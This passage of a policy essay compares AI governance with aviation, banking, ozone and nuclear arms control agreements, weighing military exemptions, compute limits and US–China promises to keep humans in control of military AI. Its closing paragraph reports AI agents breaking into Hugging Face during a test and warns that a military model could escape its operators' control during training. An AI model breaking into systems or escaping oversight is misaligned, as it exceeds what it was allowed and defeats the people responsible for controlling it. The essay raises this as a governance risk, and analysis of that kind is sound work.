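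Russia is still a member of ICAO. Under Article 93 *bis*, a state loses its membership if the UN General Assembly recommends barring it from UN agencies. Governments wrote that rule in 1947 with Franco's Spain in mind. The Assembly has condemned the invasion of Ukraine several times but has not made that recommendation for Russia. Airlines from China, India and the Gulf still cross Russia, and expelling it would make those flights less safe without helping Ukraine.

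### Banking and ozone during the war

The Bank for International Settlements suspended Russia's central bank from all its services and meetings on 10 March 2022. Russia could therefore no longer take part in the Basel Committee, which meets at the bank, though the Committee still counts it among its 28 jurisdictions. The Committee continued to work without Russia and agreed a standard for banks' holdings of crypto-assets that December. Because the Committee decides by consensus, Russia's absence removed a possible veto.

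Russia kept the Basel rules, though its central bank waived the extra capital buffers when sanctions hit. The central bank began restoring them in 2024, on a schedule that runs to 2028. Russia had its own reasons to keep the rules, since a banking collapse would have hurt it first. But in 2022 the central bank let banks stop publishing much of their financial information, and foreign supervisors could no longer question Russian officials in the Basel Committee. Outsiders therefore had much less evidence of how sound the banks were.

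The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, changed least during the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both countries remained parties, continued to report their production and trade, and sent delegates to the annual meetings. The parties had no procedure for suspending a member over a war and little reason to want one, because if Russia had stopped reporting, the others would have known less about its chemicals and the ozone layer would have been no safer.

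In these years Russia mostly lost things that other states or companies could withhold, such as leases, spare parts, airspace, a Council seat and a place at meetings in Basel. It could keep doing its own part at home, and it usually gained from doing so. Universal membership also helped cooperation continue. In the much smaller Arctic Council, the seven other members paused their work with Russia in March 2022, and scientific cooperation suffered although nobody objected to the science.

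This is only somewhat encouraging, because none of the three agreements limited anything Russia needed for the war. Military needs took precedence over civil rules where the two conflicted, as with navigation signals.

### One model for civilians and soldiers

Military AI is harder to tell from civilian AI than a bomber is from an airliner, because the same model can do both kinds of work. A model that summarises legal documents can also summarise intercepted messages, and one that finds flaws in a company's software can find them in an enemy's. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from military institutes, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models to process military intelligence. Meta said the researchers had no permission, but anyone could download the weights. In mid-2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million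 each.

Governments talk about civilian laboratories as part of their defences. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury secretary calls the lead held by American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Hatz reports that critics of nuclear comparisons stress that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. That makes an AI agreement harder to write, because negotiators can't set the weapons aside and regulate the rest.

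### Exempting military use

The European Union's AI Act, which comes closest to the Chicago Convention's approach, does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies still has to follow the Act's rules for the civilian version.

An exemption like this could do far more damage in a treaty on frontier AI than it did in the ozone treaty. If 20 countries use equal amounts of a harmful gas and one gets an exemption, the treaty still removes 95 per cent of the emissions. Now suppose that 19 of 20 AI projects each carry a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the most advanced carries a 5 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is about 6.8 per cent. If the agreement makes the 19 perfectly safe but exempts the most advanced because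 an army runs it, the chance falls only to 5 per cent.

The exemption would also give a government a reason to move its leading project into the defence ministry. Nuclear inspections have a similar gap. Under the standard agreement with the IAEA, a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from normal inspections to fuel submarines, although some submarine fuel is enriched enough to make bombs. No state used this clause for half a century. Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, announced in 2021, forced diplomats to work out how the IAEA could still account for the fuel.

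For now, private companies build the leading models, and armed forces buy or adapt them. A treaty could therefore exempt military use of a model but still require its developer to test and secure it. These rules would cover most of the systems that matter. This approach would fail if governments began to train the most capable models themselves, or ordered companies to train them in secret. A state that feared losing a race would be most likely to do this.

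Some rules would be useful even with a broad military exemption. Civilian safeguards would reduce the harm done by criminals and careless companies, which mostly use models that are on sale or free to download. Governments could also borrow aviation's "due regard" clause and promise to keep their military AI agents out of other countries' hospitals and power grids. That promise would be as hard to enforce as the clause is in aviation.

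### One rule for every use

A second approach would apply the same limit to every large training run, whoever the customer is. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a similar rule in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban covered peaceful explosions too, because a state that claimed to be digging a canal could learn much the same things as one testing a bomb.

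In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1976 they set the same limit for individual peaceful nuclear explosions, so that neither could evade the first limit by calling a weapons test peaceful. Both sides observed the limits for years before the treaties took effect in 1990. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded 150 kilotons, but many seismologists thought the administration was overestimating the size of Soviet tests. The two governments later agreed to let each other measure large explosions on site.

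A limit on training compute would work the same way, since the number of operations doesn't depend on whether the model is for civilian or military use. But outsiders have no way to measure a training run comparable to the seismometers that could detect a large explosion from another continent. An all-uses rule would therefore require armies to declare their data centres and open them to inspection, the kind of demand the Chicago Convention avoided.

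A more ambitious version has already failed. In 1946 American officials proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant, because peaceful and military nuclear work overlapped so much. The Baruch Plan, the version that the United States presented to the UN, would have let the country keep its bombs until the controls were working. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

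A compute limit set today could look just as one-sided to Beijing if the United States had already trained models above it. Applying the limit equally to all new training runs would seem fairer, but the United States would still keep the models it had already trained.

### Human control of weapons

The third approach limits a few military uses without restricting development. President Biden and President Xi followed it in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but the presidents signed no treaty and set up no checks. China's agreement was new, since the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

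Neither president gave up much by making this promise, because both governments already wanted to prevent software from starting a nuclear war without their leader's approval. In the terms of Downs and his co-authors, the promise is shallow. It can still be useful if it discourages officials from automating the early stages of the decision, such as judging whether an attack is under way.

Scott Bessent described something broader on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times quotes two versions from the same television interview: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target would violate the first version but probably not the second, because a single strike is not a major operation.

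Bessent's words are the main public record of the understanding, and VOA found no written statement of what he described. The presidents had met for about an hour, according to The Straits Times. Trump's remarks were vaguer than Bessent's. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, and Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said both wanted regulations.

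China's published account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two men, and does not mention weapons or military decisions.

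The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day would have been an obvious place to write the promise down, but none of the four points in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) mentions AI. One point repeats that nuclear war must never be fought and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration anyway.

Even so, Bessent probably did not invent the understanding, because Beijing had already taken a similar position in public, though as a comment on American conduct. Sina Finance, a Chinese news site, reported that on 24 September a journalist asked a Chinese defence ministry spokesman about reports that American forces were using AI widely in their operations. The spokesman replied that people should direct military AI and that weapons should always stay under human control.

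"Human control" can mean very little. The Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation once. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean a person approving each target. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable if, among other things, nobody could stop them once they had started, but few armies would want such a weapon anyway. Both governments could probably keep the Shenzhen promise, as Bessent described it, without changing anything they plan to build.

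Neither the United States nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They could publish their military rules, compare how they train commanders, and describe in general terms when a person must approve an attack. But an outsider can't see whether a system waits for that approval, since a software setting can change it overnight. A record of approvals wouldn't prove much either, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 1,000 in less than six hours.

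The temptation to cheat is also greater than with nuclear weapons. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack without that link is harder to stop. An army that kept a person in charge of every strike might lose to one that let its drones attack on their own.

A promise about who approves attacks would also not cover some of the most serious risks of frontier AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, and no commander had ordered an attack. A military model could escape its operators' control in the same way during training, before anyone had connected it to a weapon.
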